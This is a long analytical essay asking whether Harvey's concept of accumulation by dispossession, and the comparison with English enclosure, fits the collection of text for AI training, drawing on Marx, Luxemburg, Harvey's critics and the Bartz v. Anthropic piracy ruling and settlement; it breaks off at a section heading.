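# Accumulation by dispossession and AI training data: does the enclosure comparison fit text taken without consent?

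## How text is collected for training, and why some call it dispossession

In 2003 the geographer David Harvey introduced the term "accumulation by dispossession" for building wealth by taking assets, such as common land, from the people who hold them and turning those assets into private capital. The term extends Karl Marx's account of older seizures, including the enclosure of the English commons, in which landowners turned fields that villagers had grazed and farmed under shared rights into exclusive private property. In the last few years, several scholars have applied the term, or the plainer word "enclosure", to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies build these models from enormous amounts of text, most of it from people who wrote it for some other purpose and were almost never asked for permission.

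### What a model learns, and why it takes so much text

A language model predicts text. Developers first split the collected text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the token the writer used, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) so that the writer's token would have received a slightly higher probability. This happens trillions of times. Predicting well requires grammar and facts, and often some grasp of an argument, because the next line of a proof is hard to predict without following the reasoning. The weights gradually come to encode the patterns in the writing that improve prediction.

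Once training is over, the model works from its weights alone. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tells people who ask about their personal data that its models "do not store text like a database" and cannot go back to the original material. That is right as a general description, but models can still reproduce some passages word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a recent model with a Korean emphasis, gives a figure of about 8.2 trillion tokens of training text. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, gives 30 trillion for the main phase of training. A token is usually taken to be roughly three-quarters of an English word, so 30 trillion tokens would fill about 200 million books, although a good part of the text is computer code.

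Developers collect so much text partly to cover more facts. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a model knows little beyond its training data, and many facts appear on only a handful of pages. Larger models also need more text. MAI-Thinking-1 uses about 35 billion weights for any one token, and Microsoft AI typically trains its main models on 500 to 1,000 tokens per active weight, which puts the requirement in the tens of trillions of tokens. Repeating the same text is a poor substitute for new text. Microsoft AI reports that once a model has used up what is new in a collection, more tokens add little, and that repetition is a main cause of memorisation. Developers therefore want a great deal of different text from a great many writers.

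### How the text reaches developers

The main source of training text is the open web. A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation, publishes its copies for anyone to use, and its archive for November 2026 alone holds 2.2 billion pages. Large companies also run their own crawlers. Microsoft copied about 1.2 trillion pages this way for MAI-Thinking-1. Filters for adult material, piracy sites and breaches of company policy cut that to 794 billion, and removing duplicates left about 190 billion. For general English pages, a scoring model then removed the bottom 70 per cent, and further checks left about 4.6 billion documents. So a company may copy a page and never train on it, and copying affects far more writers than training does.

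Much of what survives seems to be ordinary people's writing. European law requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content (European Commission, *General FAQ*). In Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), web hosts, blogging platforms, social networks and online shops account for a large share of the most heavily crawled sites. Microsoft had advertised the model as trained on "clean and commercially licensed data". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) at first wondered whether this meant Microsoft had built a useful model without an unlicensed copy of the web, but after reading the technical report he concluded that the model had the same licensing problems as all the other major models.

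Shadow libraries are online collections of books and papers copied without the rightsholders' permission. They supply material that crawlers cannot reach because it is behind a paywall or exists only in print. Tvorun-Dunn's *The Assetization of Research* recounts accusations that OpenAI and Meta both trained on texts from LibGen, Sci-Hub and Anna's Archive. Microsoft says it excludes sites on the US government's list of notorious piracy markets.

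Some training text comes from platforms whose users wrote it. A platform can sell access to its users' posts. OpenAI announced a deal with the discussion site Reddit in the months up to May 2024, according to KubeDojo's *Data Labor and the Copyright Reckoning*. A platform can also train its own models on what its users write. Microsoft trained on conversations with its consumer chatbot Copilot unless the user had objected, and it filtered out identifying details first. These conversations were used late in training, mostly as prompts for the model to answer, so they played a different role from the crawled pages.

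AI companies also license text. Microsoft AI acquires books and journals from various providers, some through direct agreements with publishers, and keeps the list of its suppliers confidential. A licence is an agreement with the rights holder, which for much published work is a company, not the writer. It may also come after the text has been taken. Tvorun-Dunn quotes the academic publisher Sage, then in talks about licensing, as believing that technology companies had already harvested much of its content.

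### Who gets to refuse

Under an opt-in rule, a company may use a person's text only after that person agrees. Under an opt-out rule, it may use the text unless the person objects. Claude users have had both. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on their conversations only if they had switched the setting on. Under the terms that took effect on 25 September, it may train on them unless users switch the setting off, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Users are as free to decide as before, but Anthropic may now use the conversations of anyone who does nothing, and most people leave most settings alone.

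The nearest thing to an opt-out on the open web is robots.txt, a plain text file in which a site owner lists the parts of the site that named crawlers should stay out of. The file is a request and does not block crawlers that ignore it. Microsoft says its crawler follows the file, and Anthropic said the same of its own crawler in its *Model Training Notice*, which it has since replaced.

Robots.txt has serious gaps as a way of refusing collection. Only the site's owner can edit it, so it gives no control to a person who posts on a forum or whose article a newspaper put online. It also identifies crawlers by name, and Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* that some crawlers do not give their real names and that a name need not correspond to a purpose. An owner who tries to block AI training may also block researchers and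 web archives. Microsoft's crawler, Bingbot, gathers pages for both search and training, although the company offers page-level tags that separate some uses.

Larger organisations do use these controls. The newsletter PubTech Radar reports that 79 per cent of almost 100 leading British and American news sites block at least one training crawler. It also relays another source's finding that large news publishers lost 14 per cent of their human visitors after blocking AI crawlers. If that figure is sound, publishers lose readers by refusing.

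An objection also comes too late once a model is finished. Noroozian and colleagues see no effective remedy after a developer has released a trained model's weights to the public, because nobody can recall the copies. An author whose book sits in a shadow library cannot opt out by editing a file, and neither can a scholar whose publisher licenses its whole catalogue. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) describes rules on scraping that differ between jurisdictions.

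### Four kinds of text

Training collections include writing by authors in very different positions, so a charge of dispossession might hold for some of it but not the rest. Copyrighted works, such as novels, news stories and journal articles, are the most familiar case. They have an identifiable owner with legal rights, and Microsoft confirms that its training data includes protected material.

Text held as a commons is different because a community writes and maintains it under shared rules, and others may reuse it on stated terms. Wikipedia and open source code are the usual examples. Noroozian and colleagues also count the volunteers, archives and museums that maintain such collections as part of the commons. No single owner can give or refuse consent for everyone involved.

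People who write personal text, such as blog posts, forum confessions and conversations with a chatbot, often have more at stake in privacy than in property. Anthropic acknowledges that the material it gathers will incidentally contain names, contact information and biographical details, and that it has limited ability to trace one person's information in the training data afterwards.

Indigenous languages and knowledge raise a further difficulty, because authority over a ceremonial story may rest with a people, while copyright is designed around individual authors. There is still pressure to collect such material. An essay on the website Bot Populi cites a survey that classes over 90 per cent of the world's languages as "low-resource", meaning that developers have too little text in them to build models that work well. Leaving a language out therefore disadvantages its speakers, but so does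 scraping it without their consent. The four kinds overlap. A Wikipedia article is both under copyright and part of a commons, and a blog post is usually both personal and protected.

### The claim, premise by premise

*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the people who create training data have little agency over its use and see little of the economic benefit. That complaint requires no theory of capitalism. People who call the collection of text dispossession go further and claim that, like the seizure of land, it is a way capital forms.

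Tvorun-Dunn, of the University of Tokyo, has made the most explicit case that dispossession applies to written work, on the website of the geography journal *Antipode*. Tvorun-Dunn argues that using academic writing to train commercial models "constitutes an act of accumulation by dispossession", and means this literally.

Academics write and review largely without pay, and over the decades a few publishers have acquired the rights to much of their work. Tvorun-Dunn counts this as an earlier, limited round of dispossession, in which authors lost control of their working conditions but kept certain rights in the work itself. Tvorun-Dunn argues that AI removes that limit because companies now take the texts too, by scraping them and using pirated copies. There is good evidence that companies do this, and the section on copyrighted works describes how.

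Publishers that hold rights in bulk can then sell access to the texts as assets. A single article is worth very little as training data, but a catalogue of millions is worth a great deal. Authors have no say in these deals and cannot withdraw what they have already published. Pooley's *Large Language Publishing* places the trade in a longer campaign by commercial publishers to mine scholars' work for products. The sales are an awkward example of seizure, because the authors signed over the rights by contract. Tvorun-Dunn would reply that the contracts themselves resulted from the earlier dispossession, since scholars could hardly publish anywhere else. The sections on the commons and on unpaid labour assess that reply.

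The remaining premise, about copying, is false as written. Tvorun-Dunn holds that language models "have no creativity" and can only copy earlier sources, so any text may return as a rival product and the author's ownership becomes meaningless. The essay describes a model as accessing a vast repository of texts when it answers, but trained models do not work that way. Models have also produced new mathematics, as Williams (2026) acknowledges in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, a severe attack on the industry. Models do memorise some text, but developers treat this as a fault and remove duplicates to reduce it.

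The argument might work as well with a weaker premise, that a model can take over some of a scholar's work without repeating the scholar's sentences. In *The Relic Condition*, Deng and Liu (2026) extracted the habits of reasoning of two humanities and social science scholars from their publications and wrote them up as instructions for a general-purpose model. They then asked three senior academics to judge the peer reviews, supervision and lectures of the resulting "scholar-bots". No overall assessment placed either bot below Senior Lecturer in the Australian system, which is roughly a tenured associate professor in the United States. The evidence is thin, because it covers only two scholars in one subfield, and Deng and Liu did not tabulate how ordinary chatbots did on the same tasks or train a model on the scholars' texts. Still, it gives some reason to think that substitution can happen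 without verbatim copying. The section on what writers lose tests both versions of the premise.

### Literal or figurative

Deng and Liu also apply Harvey's concept literally, calling the extraction of scholars' reasoning "a new instance of this logic". They concede that the publications stay in circulation, and say the loss is in the "operative value" that others can now use without the author. Murdock (2025) is also literal. *Artificial intelligence as primitive accumulation* traces a continuous history from the English enclosures to today's AI companies, but mostly covers energy, water, land, minerals and hidden labour. Timcke's *The Enclosure of the Mind* gives a Marxian account in which knowledge is separated from the people who have it and becomes infrastructure that others own and rent out. The Bot Populi essay also uses "enclosure" literally, for proprietary models and for companies'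 trade secret claims over their datasets. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, whom Deng and Liu cite, call the appropriation of data from human life a new form of colonialism, and mean that as more than a figure of speech.

Others are less definite. A contributor to the Green European Journal calls generative AI a tool for dispossession and writes of commons that are "not fenced but scraped", a phrase somewhere between literal description and metaphor. In a 2016 paper subtitled "new metaphors for daily data", Thatcher, O'Sullivan and Mahmoudi applied Harvey's term to the data that online platforms collect. Tvorun-Dunn draws on their work.

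Williams is the clearest about making a comparison rather than a literal claim. On this view, AI works differently from the historical enclosures, since companies deploy something new, the trained model, and in a narrow sense leave the existing commons untouched. But both turn common wealth into private gain and damage the communities that maintain the commons. If writers keep their texts and can go on using them, anyone making the literal claim has to explain what was taken from those writers, whereas Williams has to show only that AI resembles enclosure in the respects that made enclosure wrong.

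## What accumulation by dispossession means and when it applies

Both the literal claim and the comparison depend on what dispossession means, and not all writers define it the same way. The concept comes from Marxist political economy, which explains capitalism through the relation between people who own land, machines and money and people who have to work for them. Karl Marx published the original version in 1867, and Rosa Luxemburg revised it in 1913, long before Harvey renamed it. Theorists of settler colonialism such as Glen Coulthard later criticised the concept as Eurocentric and rebuilt it around the relation between coloniser and colonised. The section on colonialism discusses their version. A reader can use most of the concept without accepting the rest of Marx's economics, but Harvey's explanation of when dispossession speeds up depends on a Marxist theory of crisis.

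### Marx on where capital came from

On Marx's theory, employers make a profit because workers produce more value than they receive in wages, and capital grows as employers reinvest that profit. But hiring anyone already requires money, land and tools, as well as people who have none of these and therefore need a job. Marx's starting puzzle was that capitalism seems to need its own results before it can begin. Adam Smith had assumed an earlier round of accumulation, and a popular story held that frugal, hard-working people had built up wealth while lazy people had spent theirs. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx compares that story to original sin in theology and replies that in actual history "conquest, enslavement, robbery, murder" were the main means of accumulation.

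Marx kept Smith's idea under the ironic label "so-called primitive accumulation", in which "primitive" translates a German word meaning "original". He defines it as "the historical process of divorcing the producer from the means of production". The means of production are what people need to do their work, which for a peasant is chiefly land and animals. The separation turned land and tools into capital and people who had worked for themselves into wage workers. Marx calls these workers free both because no master owns them and because they own no means of production.

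### What commoners lost in England

England was Marx's main example. According to Marx, most English people in the fifteenth century farmed their own plots, and even labourers who worked for wages had a cottage with four acres or more. They also had the right to use the common land, where they grazed cattle and collected timber, firewood and turf. Commoners could rely on this right every year, but they could not sell the common or keep other commoners off it. Richard Price, an eighteenth-century writer whom Marx quotes, describes small farmers who lived partly on sheep, poultry and pigs kept on the common and had "little occasion to purchase any of the means of subsistence".

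Large landowners began taking this land on a large scale in the late fifteenth century, when the price of wool rose and sheep became more profitable than tenants. They pulled down houses and turned ploughed fields into pasture. For about 150 years the law restricted this, though Marx thinks the restrictions achieved nothing. An Act of 1489 prohibited the destruction of farmhouses with twenty acres or more attached, and an Act of 1533 limited owners to 2,000 sheep at a time when some had 24,000.

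Landowners did not always need open force to take land. Thomas More wrote in *Utopia* that they turned people out "by trick or by main force", or mistreated them until they sold (quoted in Dawson's *Introduction* to a 2010 journal issue on new enclosures). Few readers would say that those who sold did so freely. A contract therefore does not rule out dispossession, which matters for writers whose publishers hold their rights by contract.

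In the eighteenth century Parliament went from opposing enclosure to authorizing it. Each enclosure Act usually covered one parish or manor, where it ended common rights and had commissioners divide the land into plots with one owner each. Marx calls these Acts "decrees of expropriation of the people" because the landowners who gained from them also dominated the Parliament that passed them. He says 3,511,770 acres of common land were enclosed between 1801 and 1831, and asks whether the farming population ever received "a farthing of compensation" for it.

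When commons were enclosed, commissioners normally gave a plot to anyone who could prove a legal right of common. Labourers who had used the common only by custom usually got nothing. New owners had to pay to fence their plots, and a small plot could be worth less than the grazing it replaced. Marx was making a case against enclosure, relied heavily on hostile pamphlets, and conceded that the early chroniclers exaggerated, so his account needs some discounting.

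Price's main point still holds after that discount, because people on both sides of the argument agreed on it. He expected small farmers to become hired labourers, "under a necessity of going to market for all they want". A supporter of enclosure, writing against Price, accepted that it would turn them into people "who must work for others" and counted this as an advantage, because the nation would get more labour out of them. Commoners who lost grazing and fuel therefore also lost the ability to turn down a bad wage.

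Supporters of enclosure could also argue that it raises output. Dawson quotes John Locke's seventeenth-century argument that an enclosed and cultivated acre yields ten times as much as an equally rich acre lying waste in common, so whoever encloses land adds to the stock of mankind. Even if Locke's figure was right, the people who had been using the land still lost it. Total output can rise while some people lose their living, so showing that AI is useful to the public does not by itself answer a charge of dispossession.

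### Four processes that can come apart

Several things happen together in the English story, but they don't always. The political theorist Robert Nichols, in *Disaggregating primitive accumulation*, separates four of them: dispossession, the creation of a class of wage workers, the formation of markets, and the split of farming from industry.

Marx quotes a description of North American settlers among whom the market and the split had not yet developed. They farmed, but they also spun, wove, built their own houses and made their own soap and candles. Households like these buy little, so manufacturers have only a small market. English commoners who lost their land had to buy bread and cloth, and specialised farms and workshops grew up to sell these to them.

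Nichols argues that Marx treated the four processes as one package and that most later writers did the same. As a result, they expect every case of dispossession to show all four, and when one is missing they either force the case to fit or dismiss it. Two of Marx's own examples show why this is a mistake.

One example is the Duchess of Sutherland's clearance of her estate in the Scottish Highlands. By Marx's account, the land belonged by custom to the clan, and the chiefs converted their nominal title into private ownership. Between 1814 and 1820 the Duchess cleared about 15,000 people, some 3,000 families, from 794,000 acres. Her agents burned the villages, and British soldiers enforced the evictions. She rented the families about 6,000 acres of waste land on the coast, two acres per family. She divided the interior into 29 sheep farms, and by 1835 it held 131,000 sheep.

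The Duchess wanted sheep. Some of the people she evicted may have ended up in wage work, but she did not clear the land in order to supply anyone with workers. (Highland history is not quite so tidy. Marx also reports that in the eighteenth century the authorities forbade evicted Gaels to emigrate, with the aim of pushing them into Glasgow and other manufacturing towns.)

Edward Gibbon Wakefield, an English promoter of colonies, wanted them to have wage workers because he had noticed that capital was of little use where anyone could get land. Marx retells his story of a Mr Peel, who took £50,000 worth of goods and 3,000 working people to Western Australia. The workers soon left, and Peel had no servant even to make his bed. Wakefield's remedy was for the government to put an artificially high price on colonial land. Immigrants would then have to work for wages for years before they could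 afford a farm, and the government would spend the proceeds on bringing over more poor people to replace them. Britain tried the scheme for some years. Marx calls it a fiasco because emigrants went to the United States instead.

Nichols also argues that the first landowners who enclosed commons cannot have been aiming to supply labour to a capitalist system, because no such system existed yet. Someone like Wakefield could dispossess people for that purpose only once capitalism was established. Creating wage workers is therefore a possible effect of dispossession, and sometimes its motive, but not part of its definition. If this is right, a company could dispossess writers without wanting to put them out of work, and evidence about its intentions would do little to settle whether it had dispossessed them.

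### Why Luxemburg and Harvey made it a continuing process

Marx mostly placed primitive accumulation in the past, when governments used law and violence to drive people into wage work. Under a statute of 1547, anyone who refused to work could become the slave of the person who reported them. Once capitalism was established, Marx thought, the "dull compulsion of economic relations" was enough to keep people in wage work, because those without land had to take a job or go hungry. Employers then needed direct force "only exceptionally".

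The term "extra-economic" comes from the contrast between wage labour and slavery or feudalism. Egan (2022), in *The Place of War in Marxist Analyses of Primitive Accumulation*, points out that under slavery and feudalism everyone could see the power involved, because one person legally owned another or a lord demanded rent and unpaid labour from peasants. An employer and a worker meet as legal equals and sign a contract. Extra-economic means are any way of getting something other than through such a contract, including force, fraud and the use of legal power.

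Luxemburg, a revolutionary and economist, rejected the idea that the violent stage was over. In a passage that Harvey quotes at length, she describes accumulation as having two sides. One takes place in the factory, the mine and the market, where "peace, property and equality prevail", at least on the surface. The other takes place between capitalism and surrounding societies that are not yet capitalist, where "force, fraud, oppression, looting" are in plain view. She thought both belonged to one process. In *The Accumulation of Capital*, she describes imperialism as competition between capitalists for what remains of the non-capitalist world, and argues that military force has accompanied capital in every phase of its history.

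Luxemburg argued that capitalists need customers outside the system because workers cannot afford to buy everything they produce. Harvey (2003), in *The New Imperialism*, finds this unconvincing, because capitalists who reinvest their profits create demand themselves. He keeps her two sides of accumulation but replaces this explanation. He also drops the idea that capital can only take from societies that were outside it from the start. Governments can create a new outside by selling off public housing or water supplies, and a financial crisis can create one by forcing owners to sell businesses cheaply.

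Harvey uses a new name because he finds it "peculiar to call an ongoing process 'primitive' or 'original'" when governments and companies are still doing nearly everything Marx listed. Marx had assumed honest markets, private property and freedom of contract in order to show that capitalism produces inequality even when everyone follows the rules. Harvey admires the argument but thinks these assumptions encouraged later Marxists to treat robbery as a thing of the past.

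Harvey takes from Marx a list of processes that includes the eviction of peasants, the conversion of common, collective and state property into exclusive private property, colonial appropriation of resources, the slave trade, and the use of debt. He adds newer mechanisms, such as patenting genetic material and turning culture into commodities, which the section on the commons discusses. The state matters in all of these, partly because it decides what is legal. Most eighteenth-century enclosures were lawful, so a court ruling that some form of copying is legal would not settle whether that copying is dispossession.

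Harvey uses a theory of crisis to explain why dispossession is more common at some times than at others. He calls it overaccumulation when capital lies idle because its owners can find no profitable use for it. Dispossession helps by releasing assets "at very low (and in some instances zero) cost", which the owners of idle capital can put to use immediately. One of his examples is the British sale of public housing under Margaret Thatcher. Tenants bought their homes cheaply and did well at first, but speculation eventually pushed poorer people out of central London. Another is the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, when foreign companies bought local firms at a fraction of their former value.

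In his 2004 essay *The 'New' Imperialism*, Harvey is more exact about the timing, writing that dispossession goes on in every period and "picks up strongly" when ordinary growth runs into such a crisis. Because he believes it also happens in good times, a shortage of profitable investments cannot be part of the definition. The link between such shortages and dispossession is a historical claim, and someone could reject it and still accept that a particular seizure of assets was dispossession.

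Harvey does not think dispossession is always bad on balance. In *The New Imperialism* he distinguishes seizures that make economic growth possible from seizures that destroy growth already under way, and he suspects that Indonesia's poor suffered more from the 1997 collapse than from the industrialisation before it. He even favours some limited forms, such as land reform, which takes estates from large landowners. The term "dispossession" describes how wealth changed hands and who lost out, but does not settle whether anyone should have stopped it.

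### The objection that the concept covers too much

Harvey's examples range widely. They include Enron employees who lost their pensions when the company collapsed, and "flipping", in which a dealer buys a run-down house for very little, paints it, and sells it with a mortgage to a poor family that later loses it. He calls flipping "accumulation by dispossession" but grants that it is "not exactly illegal". Because the term covers both flipping and the burning of Highland villages, it may not explain much about either.

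The historian Robert Brenner, in a 2006 critique of Harvey's book, argued that accumulation by dispossession took in many things that are a normal part of established capitalism. Nichols complains that Harvey's version is "essentially a stand-in for privatization" and has lost its connection with land. That seems unfair, because the words Nichols quotes as Harvey's definition are the novelist Arundhati Roy's description of privatisation, which Harvey cites, and Harvey's list contains much that is not privatisation. Nichols also reports a warning from Onur Ulas Ince that is harder to dismiss, that the meaning of primitive accumulation becomes less precise as writers apply it to more and more cases.

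Late in *Capital*, Marx distinguishes between seizing property from people who work for themselves and the ordinary competition in which large capitalists take over small ones. Only the first is primitive accumulation. Harvey's examples blur this distinction, because hedge funds, takeovers and bargain purchases of Asian companies are largely cases of capitalists taking from other capitalists. Contretemps' *Accumulation par dépossession et luttes anticapitalistes*, a historical essay in French, argues that the two kinds of taking are hard to separate in practice in a mature capitalist economy but should be kept separate in theory. The distinction matters for training data because a dispute between a newspaper group and an AI company appears to be between two capitalists, while a dispute between a blogger and an AI company does not.

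The sociologist Daniel Bin gives the most detailed version of the objection and also offers a repair. He argues that dispossession and accumulation are different things, and that Harvey never shows how one leads to the other. Marx's rate of profit is s ÷ (c + v), where s is the surplus that workers produce beyond their wages, c is the cost of equipment and materials, and v is the cost of wages. Exploitation raises the rate by increasing s, while dispossession can raise it by lowering c or v. A firm that spends 60 on materials and 40 on wages and makes a surplus of 20 has a profit rate of 20 per cent. If it can take half of its materials for nothing, its costs fall to 70 and the rate rises to about 29 per cent, although its workers are no more exploited than before.

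Bin then distinguishes dispossession that only moves existing wealth around, such as the tax exemptions that Brazil gave the organisers of the 2016 Olympics, from dispossession that expands capital. The second kind does this either by evicting people and turning what they lived off into means of production, or by turning something people relied on, such as public healthcare, into a commodity they have to buy. He says privatisation only moves wealth around, because a publicly owned company that changes hands was already producing things with hired workers.

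This is a fair criticism of how loosely Harvey connects the two halves of his phrase, but Bin's treatment of privatisation is too quick. Harvey describes how South African water utilities began charging households the full cost of supply. Many families could not pay and were cut off, and people died of cholera after turning to other sources of water. This was more than a change of owner, and it fits Bin's own category of people being denied what they lived on.

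Bin's revision is also awkward to apply to training data, because both of his expanding types of dispossession require that people become dependent on wages. Companies do use scraped text as an input to production, often without paying for it, but most of the people who wrote it already had jobs and still have them. By his standard, collecting text might lower a company's costs without being the kind of dispossession that makes capital grow.

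Harvey in effect accepts the charge that his concept is loose. He says that dispossession takes many forms and that much about it is "contingent and haphazard", and he looks for its unity in the role of finance and the state, which tie these scattered seizures to the growth of capital. The concept's breadth also had a political purpose, because many of the largest protests of the period were about dams, water charges, forests and land, and a left that thought only about wages had little to say to them. Levien (2013), in *The Politics of Dispossession*, makes the same point about analyses built on the position of wage workers. But a term that is useful for bringing movements together can still be too vague to decide whether a new case belongs. The critics are right on this point, and applying the concept to text requires stricter criteria than Harvey's list.

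Levien gives the best short definition. In an article that Nichols quotes, he says accumulation by dispossession happens when someone uses "extra-economic coercion" to seize what people work with, what they live on, or wealth that a society shares, and the seizure serves to build up capital. This excludes most ordinary business, including hostile takeovers and unlucky investments. It would also exclude house flipping, unless the dealer lied to the buyer. Harvey's general statement of the idea is similar, though his examples are looser. The abstract of the French version of his essay, Harvey (2004), in *Le « Nouvel Impérialisme »*, contrasts growth through purely economic pressure with growth through extra-economic coercion.

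### Six conditions

Six conditions emerge from these writers. No single author sets them out as a list, and the English commons meet all of them.

1. Prior holding: a person or community had the asset, or a right or settled custom of using it, before the taker came along. This comes from Marx, whose commoners and clans mostly held rights of use. Formal ownership is not necessary, but land that nobody was using would fail.
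2. Taking outside exchange: the taker gets the asset by force, fraud or legal power, instead of buying it from the people who hold it. This is Levien's condition, and Luxemburg's before him. A sale can still meet it if someone used these means to extract the sale.
3. Separation: the people who held the asset lose it, or can no longer use it as they did. This is the centre of Marx's definition.
4. Exclusive control: the taker can keep others out, or charge them for access. Harvey takes this from Marx, in the form of the conversion of shared rights into exclusive private property.
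5. Profitable use at little cost: the taker pays far less than the asset is worth and uses it to make money. This is Harvey's. Some Highland landlords cleared land for the love of hunting and others to rent it to hunters, and only the second group meets the condition.
6. Dependence: people who have lost the asset must now get what it gave them on the market, usually by working for someone who owns what they lack. This is Marx's "dull compulsion".

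The conditions are independent. A factory that poisons a fishery separates the fishing families from their living without giving anyone exclusive control of the fish. A company might acquire exclusive control over something new it made from shared material while leaving the material where it was. Separation and exclusive control are the hardest conditions to apply to text, since a copied essay stays with its writer. The sections on what writers lose and on the commons cover these two conditions in turn.

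Authors disagree about how many of the six conditions a case must meet. Marx's English example meets them all, but he was describing one history, not writing a checklist. Harvey is the most permissive in practice. He insists on cheap assets and profitable use, but his examples often lack dependence or involve a lawful sale. Levien judges a case by how the taker got the asset, and his definition does not mention exclusive control or what happens to the people who lose it. Bin would require dependence, at least for any dispossession said to expand capital.

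Nichols comes close to the opposite view. He treats the creation of wage workers as a separate process that may or may not follow dispossession, so a case could be dispossession in the full sense without meeting the sixth condition. But he insists on separation, and he is strict about what people must be separated from. A stolen bicycle is taken away from its owner, whereas when a landlord takes land, the people are forced to move and lose the ground on which they had produced everything else. On this view, dispossession is fundamentally about land and the productive powers of nature, and exploitation better explains unequal control of things people have made. Writing is something people have made, so if Nichols is right, the comparison fails regardless of the six conditions. The section on unpaid labour considers whether he is right.

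## Whether copyrighted works were taken without consent, and by what means

Copyrighted works should meet the first two conditions, prior holding and taking outside exchange, more easily than any other text. A novelist has a legal title, whereas many English commoners had only custom to rely on. The evidence of what AI companies did is also better, because authors who sued them obtained internal messages and testimony. It is harder to settle how much the title covers. The companies mostly accept that authors own their books but deny that ownership includes a right to stop anyone from learning from those books.

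### What copyright gives its holder

In the United States, only the copyright holder may copy a work, distribute copies or adapt it, for instance as a translation or a film, unless an exception applies. The holder does not control reading, or the use of the facts, ideas and methods in a book, so a historian may read every book about a war and then write a rival one. Training is hard to classify because a company makes complete copies of a book to do something that resembles reading it.

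Writers often don't hold the copyright in their work. A newspaper usually owns what its staff reporters write, while novelists more often keep the copyright and license it. When a developer copies a news archive, the copyright holder is therefore usually another company. The reporters may lose something too, but copyright gives them no claim.

### How Anthropic got its books

The fullest account of a company collecting books comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit that Andrea Bartz and two other authors brought in 2024. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In early 2021 Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books he knew were pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from the shadow library LibGen, and in July 2022 the company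 added at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. Engineers picked books for training from the resulting central library, and Anthropic also kept the pirated books it had decided not to train on.

Alsup wrote that the company could have bought books from the start but preferred to steal them, to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse, although another large technology company soon signed such a deal. His team instead bought millions of printed books, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

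Alsup also accepted, for the purposes of his ruling, that Anthropic could have trained its models without these books, or any books at all, by spending more on staff writers, engineers and electricity. Copying the books lowered its costs, much as in Bin's arithmetic about cheap inputs.

### Whether copying without a licence counts

I have little hesitation in counting the pirated books as taken outside exchange. Marx's English history includes fraud and theft as well as force, and in all of these the holder has no chance to refuse or to name a price. An author whose book a company downloads from LibGen has none either. Levien defines dispossession in terms of coercion, and Anthropic coerced no authors, few of whom can have known at the time that it had their books. Piracy therefore fails the second condition on a strict reading, but that reading is too strict because it would also exclude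 the fraud and theft in Marx's account.

But this condition is easy to meet. A student who downloads a textbook from the same site also takes it outside exchange, and few people would call the student a dispossessor. Piracy is therefore weak evidence of dispossession unless the other conditions also hold, especially separation and profitable use.

Anthropic did pay for some of its books. The money went mostly to booksellers, and authors earn nothing from second-hand sales, but it would be odd to call every second-hand sale dispossession. If Anthropic dispossessed anyone by using these books, it did so by training on them, not by buying them.

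News on the open web falls between the two. A news site lets people read in return for subscribing or seeing advertisements, and it lets search engines copy its pages because they send readers back. A training crawler takes the same text and may give neither money nor readers in return. The publisher never agreed to this, although it put the pages where any program could fetch them. Where the publisher has blocked the crawler or put the text behind a paywall, there is a stronger case that the text was taken outside any exchange.

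### What the judge decided

Alsup had to decide whether the copying was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. A "transformative" use, one that serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original, counts in the copier's favour. Alsup applied the factors separately to each set of copies.

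Alsup held that training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". He assumed in the authors' favour that the models had memorised their books, but the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given users infringing text, and Anthropic had added software to filter it out. He said the case would be different if Claude had given users such text. He allowed the scanning of purchased books on the narrower ground that each digital file replaced one paper copy and nothing in the record showed that Anthropic had passed any of the files on.

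Alsup ruled that Anthropic's pirated library was not fair use. He wrote that anyone who copies a textbook from a pirate site "has infringed already, full stop". He doubted that a later fair use could ever excuse such a copy, but he ruled against Anthropic because it had built a permanent, general-purpose library and kept books in it whether or not it trained on them. Buying the same titles later did not cancel the infringement.

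The authors argued that training without payment destroyed a market in which they could have sold training licences. Alsup assumed that such a market could develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to exploit it. If he is right, authors had a right to control copies of their books but never held a right to control training, so training on a lawful copy took nothing that the law regarded as theirs.

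### What Anthropic paid for

Only the claims over the pirated library would have gone to trial, but damages could have run into hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). She rejected objections that the sum was too small and awarded the authors' lawyers just over $101 million of the $187.5 million they requested. Some authors and publishers left the settlement and are still suing Anthropic separately.

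Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports a payment of about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, of which rightsholders have claimed about 91 per cent. Authors often have to share each payment with their publishers. The $3,000 is about four times the usual legal minimum of $750 a work and far below the $150,000 maximum for deliberate infringement.

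The settlement covered 482,000 books, compared with seven million pirated copies, partly because the collections contained duplicates and partly because it was limited mostly to books registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Some objectors complained that it wrongly left out other owners. English enclosure commissioners similarly distinguished provable rights from mere custom.

The settlement covers past piracy but does not license future training, and Anthropic keeps the models it has already trained. After the approval, the company stressed Alsup's finding that training on books is fair use, "which remains the law today". This overstates the ruling's effect, because one district judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

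### The case that learning is not taking

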